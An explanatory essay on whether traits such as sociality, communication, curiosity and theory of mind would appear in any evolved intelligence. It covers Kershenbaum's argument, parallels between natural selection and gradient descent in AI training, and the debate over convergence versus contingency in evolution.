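# Cognitive universals predicted for any naturally selected intelligence

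## What is predicted, and why natural selection is the premise

A cognitive universal, in this report, is a mental trait expected in every intelligence produced by natural selection, on Earth or any other planet. Some biologists and astrobiologists argue that such intelligent beings would live socially, communicate, show curiosity (seeking information without an immediate reward) and have theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to others and to predict their behaviour from them. No alien life has been found against which to check these predictions. They rest on the premise that any complex living thing comes to exist through natural selection, and on a series of steps from that premise to a mind. Arik Kershenbaum, a Cambridge zoologist who studies communication in wolves and dolphins, set out a full version of the argument for general readers in his 2020 book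 *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy*.

Artificial intelligence systems are a second set of cases for this question. Engineers train them, and they did not descend from a population of ancestors. If a trait of evolved creatures also appears in these systems, it may come from the problems that evolved creatures face and have little to do with selection itself.

### The three conditions

Natural selection is the change in a population that follows when inherited differences affect how many copies or offspring each member leaves. It requires variation (members differ), heredity (offspring tend to resemble their parents) and differential success (some inherited differences affect how many offspring a member leaves). The biologist Richard Lewontin gave well-known statements of these conditions in 1970 and 1978, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares in its entry *Natural Selection*.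 Darwin's example was wolves. A long-legged wolf runs faster, catches more prey, is less likely to starve and leaves more cubs. The cubs inherit its long legs, so after enough generations most wolves have them.

Philosophers have found edge cases that Lewontin's conditions handle poorly. If two variants leave the same number of offspring on average, one will still spread if it breeds twice as fast. A population can also meet all the conditions without evolving, if it is at an equilibrium that preserves several variants. These cases do little to weaken the argument about aliens, which depends more on the fact that the conditions don't mention DNA, cells, carbon or any particular sort of planet.

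The main reason to expect natural selection elsewhere is that chance alone is very unlikely to produce complex life. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, works through Richard Dawkins's example of a combination lock with 23 wheels of 26 letters each and one correct sequence. Someone who spins every wheel afresh once a second will need about 10²⁵ years to find the sequence, while someone who keeps each correct letter and spins only the others will need about ten minutes. Large numbers of planets or organisms hardly help the first method, since a billion searchers making a billion tries each could expect to match a sequence of only about 12 letters. Evolution has no target sequence, but the lock illustrates why anything complex and improbable, such as an eye, has to build up through small improvements.

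Evolutionary biologists argue that an alien as complex as an organism either went through natural selection or came from a designer that did. Anything with a metabolism, senses or limbs looks designed, and natural selection is the only process they know of that produces the look of design without a designer. A bare self-copying molecule, by contrast, could exist without ever evolving, either because it copies itself perfectly, so that no variation arises, or because it copies itself so badly that it soon deteriorates. The claim is safer than it sounds because it covers only things that look adapted. It would not apply to an alien life form with no adaptation to its surroundings.

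Kershenbaum makes the same case in Nautilus' *Life Beyond Human Has to Play by the Rules* (2021), where he observes that science has no "Mechanism B", an alternative to natural selection, for building up complexity. He admits that it is uncomfortable to believe something just because there is no alternative. He also makes what seems a better argument, that the three conditions for natural selection are so easy to meet that most planets with life would have it even if a Mechanism B existed.

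Whether only natural selection can produce adaptive complexity is less clear. Dawkins argued in 1983, under the name "Universal Darwinism", that only Darwinian selection could in principle explain it. Lewens (2021), in *Universal Darwinism*, concludes that the thesis survives only in a hedged or loose form, because reproduction in organisms and adjustment in neural networks produce adaptation in importantly different ways. Arthur treats natural selection as one case of a wider process, cumulative selection, which needs neither a population nor reproduction, and he counts the training of a neural network as another case. If he is right, the argument from the odds establishes that accumulation is needed but not how it happens. The premise still looks sound for alien organisms, but it does not show that only natural selection could make something complex enough to think.

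### Extrapolation and theory

Most forecasts about alien life extrapolate from Earth. For example, eye-like organs have evolved here at least 40 times, so aliens probably have eyes; carbon is abundant and chemically versatile, so aliens probably consist of carbon compounds. But all the evidence comes from one planet, and no theory rules out an eyeless alien made of silicon. *Terrestrial Life in Light of the Copernican Principle* (2024) defends the method by arguing that Earth is more likely to be typical than privileged, but grants that extrapolation can lose precision as it moves away from known data. Predictions about human-like intelligence, which only one lineage has, are much further from the data than predictions about eyes.

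The other method is to start from evolutionary theory and work out what must be true of anything built by natural selection, whatever its chemistry. The worked example is the major evolutionary transition, in which individuals that could once reproduce alone come to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole, with so little conflict among them that the whole counts as an individual. For example, genes joined into genomes, one bacterial species engulfed another and the pair became the complex cell, cells formed bodies, and insects formed colonies.

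Theory has to explain how this could happen, because selection favours units that copy themselves, even at their neighbours' expense. Yet a liver cell leaves no descendants in the next generation and instead supports the sperm and eggs. The whole body grew from a single fertilised egg, a stage biologists call a bottleneck, so its cells carry the same genes, and a gene in the liver reaches the next generation equally well through the sperm. Unrelated partners need a different bottleneck, in which neither can reproduce without the other. This is now true of the two partners that merged to form complex cells, one of which became the mitochondrion, the part that produces energy. Without a bottleneck, as in slime moulds that gather from cells of mixed ancestry, cells that benefit without contributing can spread, and such groups have never become complex bodies.

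The prediction is therefore that a complex alien will be made up of former individuals that merged, in nested levels, with something at each level that aligns the interests of the parts, most likely a bottleneck. Selection may never produce anything more complex than slime on a given planet, but any alien with specialised parts must have evolved through such mergers. A single replicator that grew limbs and organs without one would refute the prediction. The prediction also depends partly on Earth, because the observation that complexity has grown through transitions comes from Earth's history, and Nautilus' *Why Darwin Needs ET* points out that biologists are still unsure how the hierarchy arose. It applies to bodies and reproduction and does not cover minds.

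### Kershenbaum's chain

Kershenbaum needs many more steps to get to minds. The economist Robin Hanson quotes the whole sequence from Kershenbaum's book in the Overcoming Bias post *A Zoologist's Guide to Our Past*. Early life draws its energy from non-living sources. Then some organisms begin to eat others, and movement, social behaviour, communication, intelligence, language and technology follow, more or less in that order. Kershenbaum writes of the final step, "It is hard to see how any other outcome is possible."

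Kershenbaum explains how most of the links work, several of them in conversation with the physicist Sean Carroll in *Arik Kershenbaum on What Aliens Will Be Like*. He argues that a world without predators is unstable because natural selection, though inefficient, is thorough, and some mutant will eventually exploit the unused food supply. Animals that hunt and flee have to solve problems quickly, which plants mostly do not. Some of these animals then benefit from living in groups. Meerkats, for example, get protection from predators and help with their young, as he told Jacqueline Garget in *The Zoologist’s Guide to the Galaxy*, a University of Cambridge feature on the book. Communication grows out of senses that animals already used to find food and detect movement. Members of a complex society also have to remember who helped yesterday and who caused trouble the day before, and decide whom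 to side with now. He argues that the need to keep track of these relationships drove human-like intelligence.

The quoted sequence does not include curiosity, which Kershenbaum argues for separately. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Extraterrestrial Life May Not Seem Entirely Alien*, he reasons that a species able to build a radio telescope must have had ancestors for whom curiosity was an advantage. Because this argument starts from the telescope, it doesn't apply to species that never build one.

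Some links are weaker than others, as he partly concedes. He told Carroll that the social explanation of human intelligence remains contentious and that nobody has a good account of why language evolved. Both admissions are in tension with the claim that it is "hard to see how any other outcome is possible". Dolphins also seem to show that a lineage can develop most of the chain without completing it. They have alliances, complex communication and great social intelligence, but he told Nautilus that they will never be technological, because they have no hands and technology would give them no advantage.

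A distinction between constraints from physics and constraints from evolution underlies the chain. Flight evolved four times on Earth, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, and each time with wings, because physics allows only a few ways to move through a fluid. He told Quanta Magazine that sociality recurs because of mathematical rules in the way evolution works. He disagrees with the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who expected a rerun of evolution to end differently, and holds that the details would change but the constrained features would return.

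Physical constraints apply to anything that flies, so aircraft have wings for the same reason birds do. Evolutionary constraints are more mixed. Kershenbaum gives two reasons for sociality. The first is kinship, which requires inheritance: a gene that inclines its bearer to help a sibling also helps copies of itself in that sibling. Kinship doesn't require sex, since even a bacterium that divides in two is more closely related to its immediate descendants than to remote ones, but Kershenbaum allows that alien heredity might work so differently that alien sociality would differ too. The second reason is mutual benefit, which requires only partners who do better together than apart. Two trained machines could benefit from each other in this way without any ancestry. "Constrained by evolution" therefore covers both pressures from selection and pressures from interacting with others, and the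 two have to be separated for each trait.

### Three strengths of claim

"Aliens will communicate" can be a claim about all evolved life, all evolved intelligence, or only species that build technology. In interviews, Kershenbaum switches between these readings, often without saying so. He borrows a joking distinction from Laurance Doyle of the SETI Institute, which searches for extraterrestrial intelligence, between "folks", who can build a radio telescope, and "critters", who can't. Many predictions about aliens are in fact about species that build technology.

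On one of the three readings, the claim that communication is universal applies to all evolved life. Kershenbaum told Carroll that all animals communicate and that plants do too, and anyone can test this generalisation against the millions of species on Earth. But this reading counts a flower's colour as communication, so communication in this sense does not imply a mind.

The claim about evolved intelligence depends on what "intelligence" means. Kershenbaum's broad definition is the ability to interpret the environment and combine information from several senses. All animals qualify under that definition, so the claim hardly changes. His narrower definition is intelligence like ours, which he traces to managing allies and rivals. A creature with that history would have had plenty to communicate about. This definition makes the claim testable, because a solitary animal that reasons well and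 rarely signals would count against it. Kershenbaum himself mentions the octopus that opens a jar to get food as a case of intelligence driven by problem-solving.

For species that build technology, the claim is that they must have language, which Kershenbaum defines as the ability to communicate an unlimited number of concepts. Building a spaceship takes many workers, who must share many ideas. This version of the claim is the most interesting but has by far the least support, because Earth has only one such species to test it on. It also seems plausible partly because considering only species that build technology excludes any intelligent species that had no use for complex language. Wolf howls and firefly flashes are good evidence that communication is widespread, but very little evidence that aliens have grammar.

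### Designed and trained systems

In Overcoming Bias, Hanson objects that any aliens humans meet will probably be far older than human civilisation, and will by then have designed most of their own stable features. He somewhat accepts that something like sex, predation, sociality and language has to precede human-level technology, but he sees no reason why child-care, pets and books should survive millions of years of redesign. Kershenbaum argues in his book that even super-intelligent artificial organisms would compete with one another and so remain subject to game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Hanson accepts the point about competition but answers that the book's arguments rest mainly on natural selection. Kershenbaum responded that they did not disagree much, and that as a zoologist he had limited post-biological evolution to one chapter.

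Game theory applies to anything with rivals, so here Kershenbaum is reasoning from the organism's situation, no longer from the process that shaped it. Natural selection is an optimiser, meaning a process that changes a system so that it does better. A system's situation is its task environment, meaning the problems, data, partners and rivals it must cope with, whatever optimiser shapes it. Trained AI systems have a different optimiser from animals but a partly similar task environment.

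Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable settings, called weights, often billions of them. A photograph enters the network as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple rule and passes the new numbers to the next layer. The last layer produces an output, such as the probability that the picture shows a dog. The output is useless if the weights are random, and nobody can write good weights by hand, so people use training to find them.

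The usual method is gradient descent, training that repeatedly adjusts a system's numerical settings in the direction that most reduces a measured error. Engineers choose the measure, called the loss, which is small when the outputs are close to the right answers. A computer then works out how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each weight went up slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient, ∇L, and one step of training is

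s → s − η∇L

where s stands for all the weights together and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If the slope for some weight is 0.2 and the learning rate is 0.1, the step lowers that weight by 0.02. The computer then draws another random batch of examples and repeats the process over a great many steps. Arthur remarks that a biologist could flip the sign of the loss and call it fitness. Still, a single network changes in place here, without parents or offspring.

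A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, often trained further by reward. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to every word or word-fragment that could come next, and training penalizes it for giving the true continuation a low probability. Almost all of the text was written by humans, a social, talkative, evolved species, which complicates any comparison between these models and animals. In *The space of minds*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls the models humanity's first contact with non-animal intelligence, but adds that the contact is muddled because they learn from human artifacts.

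In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a numerical score called the reward, and training shifts it towards the actions that scored higher. A language model might write ten answers to a mathematics problem, of which a checking program marks two correct. Training then adjusts the weights to make answers like those two more probable. Gradient descent commonly makes these adjustments too, but the signal comes from the results of the system's own actions instead of a ready-made right answer. Developers decide what to reward, which can be a correct proof, a user's approval, or a win against another trained system. Rewarding wins puts rivals into the task environment without any reproduction. Karpathy sums up the pressure on language models as "solve the problem / get the upvote" more than a tribe's survival in the jungle.

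## How natural selection and gradient descent each shape a system

In simple cases natural selection and gradient descent follow the same rule. Each moves a system along the slope of some measure of performance, and moves it further where the slope is steeper. Lande (1976), in *Natural Selection and Random Genetic Drift in Phenotypic Evolution*, derived the rule for the average value of an inherited trait, such as the size of a tooth:

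Δz̄ = G × (slope of ln W̄)

z̄ is the population's average for the trait, Δz̄ is its change in one generation, and W̄ is mean fitness, roughly the average number of offspring. The slope is the rate at which the logarithm of W̄ rises as z̄ increases. G is the genetic variance, the part of the spread among individuals that offspring inherit.

Suppose a trait's best value is 2, and an individual with value z has fitness exp(−(z − 2)²/8), a bell curve with a squared width of 4. The population starts with an average, z̄, of 0 and a variance of 1, all of it inherited and constant over time. Averaging fitness over the population adds this variance to the curve's squared width, so the slope of log average fitness is (2 − z̄)/5. Each generation, the average moves by the inherited variance times this slope. The first move is 0.4, which leaves a distance of 1.6, and the second is 0.32. Every move covers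 a fifth of the remaining distance. If offspring inherited only half of the variance, the first move would be 0.2.

The gradient step, s → s − η∇L, gives the same numbers for a network with a single weight s that starts at 0, a loss of (s − 2)²/10 and a learning rate of 1. The weight increases by 0.4 and then by 0.32. Genetic variance corresponds to the learning rate, and the negative logarithm of mean fitness corresponds to the loss.

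Both processes also get stuck in the same way. A population climbs the nearest fitness peak, as LibreTexts' textbook chapter *The Response to Phenotypic Selection* points out, and stays there even if a higher peak exists elsewhere. Chance sometimes frees it through genetic drift, which occurs because some individuals in a finite population leave more offspring by luck alone. Lande calculated that, in the long run, a population of N breeding individuals spends time at each trait value in proportion to the mean fitness at that value raised to the power 2N. If mean fitness is 1% lower in the valley between two peaks than on the peaks themselves, a population of 50 will be in the valley a little over a third as often as on a peak, and a population of 1,000 only about two billionths as often. In gradient descent, chance comes from the random batches of examples.

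### How far the likeness goes

Lande's equation assumes that the trait follows a bell curve. The Price equation, which George Price published in its general form in the early 1970s, assumes almost nothing:

Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(wΔθ)

θ is the trait and w is relative fitness, an individual's number of offspring divided by the population's average. The first term is the covariance of the two, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second is the average difference between offspring and their parents, with larger families counting for more.

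In a simplified example with four wolves, each cub has one parent. Two wolves with 60-centimetre legs leave one cub each, and two with 64-centimetre legs leave three each. If the cubs' legs are as long as their parents', the average leg length rises from 62 to 63 centimetres, and the covariance is 1. If every cub's legs are half a centimetre shorter than its parent's, the second term is −0.5 and the average rises only to 62.5.

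The covariance equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the line that best fits fitness to the trait. When individuals differ only slightly, that slope becomes the gradient that engineers use. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, builds a general formula on this fact:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The "force" f is usually the slope of performance. The "metric" M determines how far a given slope moves each trait or weight. The "bias" b covers changes from other causes, such as momentum, which carries earlier steps forward. The last term, ξ, is noise. In natural selection, M consists of the traits' variances and covariances. In Newton's method, an optimisation technique, M is the inverse of the curvature, so steps are longer where the slope changes slowly. Frank notes that natural processes determine M in evolution,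 while the designer of an algorithm chooses it.

The formula is general partly because it assumes little. Frank presents it as a way of dividing change into parts, not as an empirical hypothesis. Two processes can fit it and still have quite different slopes, metrics and noise, so fitting it is not by itself a reason to expect them to produce similar minds.

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) proves that randomly mutating a neural network and keeping or rejecting each mutation becomes gradient descent plus random noise as the mutations become very small, whatever the network's design. The procedure needs only one network, not a population. A computer adds a small random number to every weight, recalculates the loss and decides whether to keep the change. The strictest version keeps only changes that do not raise the loss, so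 the changes it keeps point, on average, in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Simulations with shallow and deep networks showed the same correspondence for mutations that were not vanishingly small.

Mutation is far less efficient than gradient descent, which calculates the downhill direction and moves along it. If each weight in a network of a million weights changes by a random amount of typical size σ, the whole mutation has a length of about 1,000σ. In a mutation that the computer keeps, only about 0.8σ of that length points directly downhill on average. The rest is sideways movement that cancels out only over many repetitions.

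Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, objects that this proof borrows from physics. Its more general version uses a "temperature" to set how often the computer accepts harmful mutations, and population genetics has no such quantity. He starts instead from a population that reproduces asexually and mutates at random. A lineage founded by one individual has no variance, so its average does not move in the first generation, however steep the slope. Mutation then adds a variance of μ², so the average moves by μ² times the slope in the next generation and 2μ² times the slope in the one after. Grimmer proves that gradient descent with the right amount of added noise faithfully simulates such a lineage, as long as the variance stays small. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, does so only after a change to its momentum.

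The proof also assumes that an individual's fitness does not depend on what others in the population do. The equivalence is therefore least secure for social behaviour, communication and theory of mind, the traits in dispute, because they all concern other individuals.

An obvious objection to all these comparisons is that natural selection works on random variation, while a gradient step is aimed. Arthur addresses this objection when he classes gradient descent as cumulative selection. His definition requires that a system varies, that some of its states last longer than others, and that each state lasts about as long as the recent ones. A network with a high loss usually has steep slopes and changes quickly, while one near a good solution barely changes, so good states last. He grants that the steps are biased but thinks that counting a biased search as selection does little harm, and he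 compares it to selective breeding. The comparison seems weak, because a breeder has to wait for useful variants to appear and then choose among them, whereas gradient descent never produces a variant and then rejects it.

Erden (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, locates the variation in the network's random starting weights. Training amplifies the useful patterns in those weights and weakens the others, but never adds new variation. Erden connects this with networks' tendency to lose old skills when they train on a new task. The mechanisms differ on either account, but the results need not, because Whitelam and colleagues' random mutations also lead downhill on the loss.

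### What selection has to work with

Selection acts on whole organisms. A wolf with long legs and poor eyesight leaves some number of cubs, and that one number affects how common the genes for both traits become. Gradient descent instead adjusts each weight using a separate slope. Reinforcement learning falls between the two. A whole answer may receive a single score, but the computer still calculates how each weight affected the probability of that answer.

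Selection also needs heritable differences that already exist. Plant breeders in Illinois raised the oil content of a line of corn from 4.7% in 1896 to 22.1% in 2004 by selecting for high oil. In one early generation, according to LibreTexts, the crop averaged 4.78% oil, the 24 plants chosen as parents averaged 5.2%, and their offspring averaged 5.1%. The offspring kept about three-quarters of their parents' advantage. If the plants had been genetically identical and no mutations had arisen, choosing the oiliest would not have raised the oil content. Gradient descent, by contrast, can improve a single network without comparing it with others.

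Another difference is how much can pass from parent to offspring. The human genome has about three billion letters of four kinds, so it can hold at most about six billion bits of information. A human brain has something like 100 trillion connections. Storing even one bit for each would take more than 10,000 times the genome's capacity. Neuroscientists call this limit the genomic bottleneck. (It is a limit on information, and is distinct from the single-cell stage that aligns the interests of a body's cells.)

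Genes therefore cannot specify each connection in a brain. Erden says the genome encodes processes that cells carry out during development, rather than a blueprint of the finished body. The growing brain, for example, makes too many connections and then prunes the weaker ones. Because genes encode processes, a small genetic change can have a large effect. In one experiment, biologists altered the regulation of eye development in fruit flies, and fairly complete eye-like structures grew on the wings.

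The bottleneck probably favours compact rules for building a brain that can learn, rather than detailed knowledge present at birth. Gradient descent has no such constraint, since it adjusts every weight directly. Copying the weights also copies everything the network has learned, whereas an animal's offspring mostly have to relearn what their parents learned. Training is therefore hard to match to any part of an animal's life, because it starts from random weights, as if no evolution had taken place, and ends with detailed knowledge of particular facts, which animals acquire within a lifetime.

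### When there is no fixed hill to climb

The picture of a population climbing a hill holds only if each trait's effect on fitness stays the same. A changing environment can alter that effect, as on the Galápagos island of Daphne Major, where selection on one species of finch reversed direction several times over a few decades. The population's own behaviour can alter it too, because in a competition for food or mates each individual's success depends on what the others do.

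Lande added a second term to his equation for such cases and found that selection can then lower mean fitness. His example is a trait that helps an individual dominate others. If the trait is body size, larger animals win more contests, so average size rises past what is best for the population. Each animal's advantage shrinks as its rivals grow, but a smaller animal would do worse. He thought such cases were fairly common and suspected that they contribute to some extinctions.

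The hawk-dove game, a standard model of animal conflict, shows this with simple numbers. Two animals meet over a prize worth 2 offspring. Hawks fight, and doves share or retreat. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning the prize or suffering an injury that costs 4, so each averages (2 − 4)/2 = −1. The payoffs, which add to whatever number of offspring an animal would have had anyway, are:

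| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk receives | −1 | 2 |
| Dove receives | 0 | 1 |

If p is the share of hawks in the population, a hawk's average payoff is 2 − 3p and a dove's is 1 − p. In a population of doves, a rare hawk gets nearly 2 while the doves get about 1, so hawks spread. They stop spreading when they make up half the population, because both types then average 0.5. Each type's payoff changes as hawks spread, so selection is not climbing a fixed fitness landscape. The population's average payoff is 1 − 2p², which falls steadily from 1 with no hawks to 0.5 with half hawks.

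Gradient descent can produce the same result. Suppose a network plays hawk with probability p against a frozen copy of itself, and engineers train it to raise its own payoff, replacing the copy after each small step. The slope of its payoff with respect to p is 1 − 2p, so the network also ends up playing hawk half the time. If the engineers instead reward it for the average payoff of both players, and update both together, the slope is −4p and the network ends up always playing dove. Selection would also favour doves if animals only met their own clones, because hawks would then earn −1 and doves 1. The outcome depends much more on who meets whom and whose payoff counts than on which optimiser is used.

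Language models mostly begin their training with no rivals of this kind, because the text they learn to predict already exists and its writers do not change it to outwit the model.

### Five features of evolved life

Many of the differences between animals and trained systems are thus differences in circumstances. Five features accompany evolved life on Earth:

1. Reproduction with inheritance. Organisms leave differing numbers of offspring, and the offspring resemble them.
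2. Partners and rivals with partly conflicting interests. Two wolves both gain from a joint hunt, but each would like more of the meat.
3. Limited energy and a risk of death. Thinking, moving and growing all use food, and some mistakes are final.
4. Data that depend on one's own actions. An animal finds out what is behind a rock only if it goes and looks.
5. A narrow channel between generations. Offspring receive a small genome, plus whatever they manage to learn from others.

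Only reproduction with inheritance belongs to selection itself. Engineers can build the other four into training while still using gradient descent. Training against other networks supplies rivals, and shared tasks supply partners. Reinforcement learning makes a system's data depend on its actions. For a narrow channel, engineers can start each new network from scratch and let it learn only from a small sample of its predecessor's output. (They can also add reproduction, by copying the more successful models, and then selection acts on the models too.)

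Scarcity and death are harder to imitate well. Engineers can penalize a system for each computation or end a trial when it fails. Grimmer cites a result that one existing training objective, MAML++, which prepares a network to learn new tasks quickly, is equivalent to a model of childhood in which every failure carries a small chance of death. The equivalence is mathematically plausible because, if each failure carries the same small risk, the logarithm of the chance of survival falls in proportion to the number of failures, and a loss that adds up errors behaves the same way. But the network survives each failure with slightly different weights, so a penalty may teach caution without reproducing all of mortality's effects on an animal.

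Researchers can then ask which of the five features each predicted trait needs. If curiosity appears in a network that has never reproduced but has to gather its own data, reproduction is not necessary for curiosity. If the curiosity disappears when engineers give the same network a fixed dataset, the need to gather data probably produced it. These comparisons are clearest in systems that have not learned from human text, because a language model may have picked up the trait from the people who wrote its training text.

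## What repeated evolution on Earth can and cannot show

Biologists compare lineages because they cannot rerun animal evolution under new conditions, the way engineers can retrain a network. Similar traits have often evolved independently, which biologists call convergence. Birds and bats both have wings, for example, but Kershenbaum told Quanta Magazine that their common ancestor was a small, lizard-like creature without any. A trait that evolved independently several times probably did not depend on one lucky event, and it may be common on other planets too.

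The opposing idea is contingency, the dependence of an outcome on earlier events that could easily have gone differently. Disagreements about alien minds are mostly about which idea fits intelligence, and both sides have evidence only from Earth.

### Replaying the tape

Stephen Jay Gould argued for contingency in his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*. He imagined rewinding the history of life to the time of the Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil bed that preserves animals from more than 500 million years ago, and letting it run again. Bayesian Spectacles' *Replaying the Tape of Life* quotes his conclusion that the chance of "anything like human intelligence" in the replay is "vanishingly small". Gould believed that luck largely decided which Burgess Shale animals left descendants. One survivor was *Pikaia*, the first known member of the chordates, the group that includes every animal with a backbone.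 If it had died out, there might have been no fish, birds or people.

Gould sometimes described the experiment as a replay from a slightly altered past and sometimes as a replay from an identical one. The philosopher John Beatty, in *Replaying Life's Tape*, argues that Gould meant the identical version. In that version, chance events along the way, such as which mutation arises first, are enough to produce a different history.

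Richard Lenski and his colleagues ran a small version of this experiment with the bacterium *E. coli*. They started twelve populations from identical cells and kept them in identical conditions, with food that included citrate, which the bacteria could not use. None of the populations had evolved the ability to use it after 30,000 generations, but one had by 31,500. The researchers had frozen samples every 500 generations, so they thawed that population's ancestors from before the change and let them evolve again several times. The ability arose repeatedly. Earlier chance changes in the population had apparently made it more likely to evolve. How repeatable an outcome is therefore depends on where the replay begins, and the same could be true of intelligence.

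### Simpson, Mayr and Sagan

The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson argued for contingency in his 1964 article "The Nonprevalence of Humanoids". He accepted that life probably exists on many planets but thought a different chain of causes would not have produced humans. He called the search for aliens a gamble "at the most adverse odds with history", as quoted in a biography on daviddarling.info.

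In *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (1996), Mayr, a leading evolutionary biologist, put numbers to this pessimism. He guessed that as many as 50 billion species have lived on Earth, and only one of them became intelligent enough to found a civilisation. Eyes, by contrast, evolved scores of times. He could think of only two explanations: either selection does not favour high intelligence, or high intelligence is extraordinarily hard to acquire. (Brains use a great deal of energy, which may be part of the difficulty.)

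Sagan, an astronomer, answered that he was interested in any creature that could build and operate a radio telescope, and that nobody was looking for humanoids. Many different evolutionary routes might lead to such a creature, so the total probability could be substantial even if each route was unlikely. This seems a good reply to Simpson. Sagan was less convincing when he added that "it is better to be smart than to be stupid". Mayr pointed out that bacteria, plants and fungi have done very well without being smart.

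Sagan's best argument was that the apparent odds of intelligence depend on whether we count species or planets. One species in 50 billion makes intelligence seem very unlikely, but one planet out of one makes it seem very likely, and Mayr used Earth as evidence while ignoring that intelligence did evolve here. Suppose each species has an independent one-in-50-billion chance of becoming intelligent, and a planet produces 50 billion species. The chance of at least one intelligent species is then 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, so Mayr's figure is compatible with intelligence on most inhabited planets.

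Earth's single case of human-like intelligence is compatible with such intelligence evolving on almost no planets. People could only have debated the question on a planet where intelligence evolved, so they were bound to find at least one case, however rare such cases are. This is an observer selection effect, a bias that arises because the evidence has to be consistent with someone being there to observe it. It makes Earth's case nearly worthless as a guide to how likely human-like intelligence is to evolve.

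### The reply from convergence

Traits that evolved many times seem to offer a way around this problem. The Cambridge palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris uses the convergences of life on Earth as his evidence in *The non-prevalence of humanoids?* (2003), a chapter that turns Simpson's title into a question. Some are behaviours, such as agriculture and warfare in ants. Another favourite example is the octopus eye, which evolved independently of the human eye but has much the same camera-like structure.

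Conway Morris (2022), in *The Paradoxes of Evolutionary Convergence*, suggests that the evolution of something like a human is inevitable. He thinks mass extinctions only speed up what would have happened anyway. If so, the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs mattered much less than Gould thought. But Conway Morris also believes that humans are alone in the galaxy. "We should not be alone, but we are," he says in the University of Cambridge's *Map of life predicts ET so where is he*. Both beliefs can be true only if something needed earlier, such as a suitable planet or the origin of life, is very rare.

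Kershenbaum takes the milder view that only the constrained features would return in a replay. But a trait can be almost certain to appear once some earlier trait exists, even if the earlier trait is a fluke. He told Carroll that all four groups that evolved flight already had jointed limbs, and that he would not expect a jellyfish to fly. Similarly, tall woody plants evolved many times, but only among plants with internal vessels for carrying water, and those vessels probably evolved once.

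### Elephants' noses

In *Paleontological Tests*, the astrophysicist Lineweaver (2007) makes the most detailed attack on convergence as evidence for alien intelligence. He calls his target the "Planet of the Apes hypothesis", after the film in which other apes take over once humans decline. Its supporters believe that animals in general tend to get smarter and that other species would fill the "intelligence niche" if humans left it empty. Frank Drake, who carried out the first radio search for aliens in 1960, told Lineweaver that brains had grown steadily throughout the fossil record in all varieties of animals.

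The main evidence for such a trend is a graph of the encephalisation quotient, or EQ, over the past 200 million years. EQ is an animal's brain weight divided by its body weight raised to a power of about two-thirds or three-quarters, scaled so that the average living mammal scores 1. Humans score about 8. The line leading to humans climbs steeply, so the graph looks at first like a general rise in intelligence.

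Lineweaver objects that researchers chose to plot EQ because humans have the highest one. An elephant doing the same would plot nose length relative to body size, find that its ancestors had shorter noses the further back it looked, and conclude that evolution favours long noses. Any species with an extreme trait has ancestors in which that trait was less extreme. Humans also have unusually small olfactory lobes, the parts of the brain that handle smell, but nobody concludes that life tends towards a poor sense of smell.

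A fair test would leave out the human line and look at lineages after they split from it. On the graph, EQ stays roughly flat in monkeys, apes, insect-eating mammals and the lower vertebrates. It rises in birds, in dolphins, and in the hoofed mammals and carnivores. Even this count overstates the trend, because some lines on the graph represent a single species and others represent thousands. Lineweaver expects that if every species had its own line, the vast majority would be flat.

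The elephant argument seems to refute Drake's claim of a steady rise in all varieties of animals. It doesn't rebut the evidence from birds and dolphins, whose brains grew after their lineages split from ours.

### One toolkit

Lineweaver replies that birds and dolphins are less independent examples than they look. Animals that evolved eyes separately did so over roughly the last 500 million years, after sharing ancestors for about 3,500 million, so they evolved apart for only about 12% of their history. When they separated, they already had the same light-sensitive proteins and the same genes for building and adjusting bodies. He compares these genes to a set of toggle switches. If the same switches flip in thousands of related species, some of those species would be likely to end up with bigger brains.

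The last common ancestor of dolphins and humans lived about 85 million years ago, so their lineages have been separate for only about 2% of the history of life. That ancestor already had a head and a small brain, which aliens would not have inherited. According to Lineweaver, heads evolved only once, and neither plants nor fungi have anything similar. He allows that the first animals with heads may have prevented other lineages from evolving them.

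The proportion of time is a crude measure, since many of those 3,500 million years went into chemistry that has little to do with brains. A better measure is how much of the machinery for intelligence the common ancestor already had. The objection is therefore strong for dolphins but weaker for octopuses, whose ancestors separated from ours about 600 million years ago.

A small calculation shows why the objection is hard to answer with more examples of the same kind. Suppose some mental trait appears in two of three lineages other than our own. (Leaving out our own removes the success that observers were bound to find.) If the chance per lineage is p, and the lineages are independent, the probability of exactly two successes is 3p²(1 − p). This is the likelihood, meaning how probable the observation would be if a given explanation were true. Three explanations are possible:

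| Explanation | Chance per lineage on Earth | Likelihood of two in three | Chance per lineage on other living planets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trait evolves easily everywhere | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| The trait is rare everywhere | 0.01 | about 0.0003 | 0.01 |
| The trait evolves easily, but only with a toolkit that one living planet in 1,000 has | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.0005 |

The observation nearly rules out the trait being rare everywhere. But it doesn't distinguish a universal from a local accident, since both give a likelihood of 0.375. Someone who started with all three explanations equally probable would end up giving a probability of nearly one half to the trait being common throughout the universe, and the same to its being nearly absent from it.

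If human-like intelligence also requires the toolkit, then anyone able to ask how common the toolkit is will find it on their own planet, however rare it is elsewhere. In that case, finding it on Earth doesn't count against the third explanation, even if only one planet in 1,000 has it. It would count against that explanation if the toolkit had nothing to do with our own existence, because Earth would then be unlikely to have something so rare.

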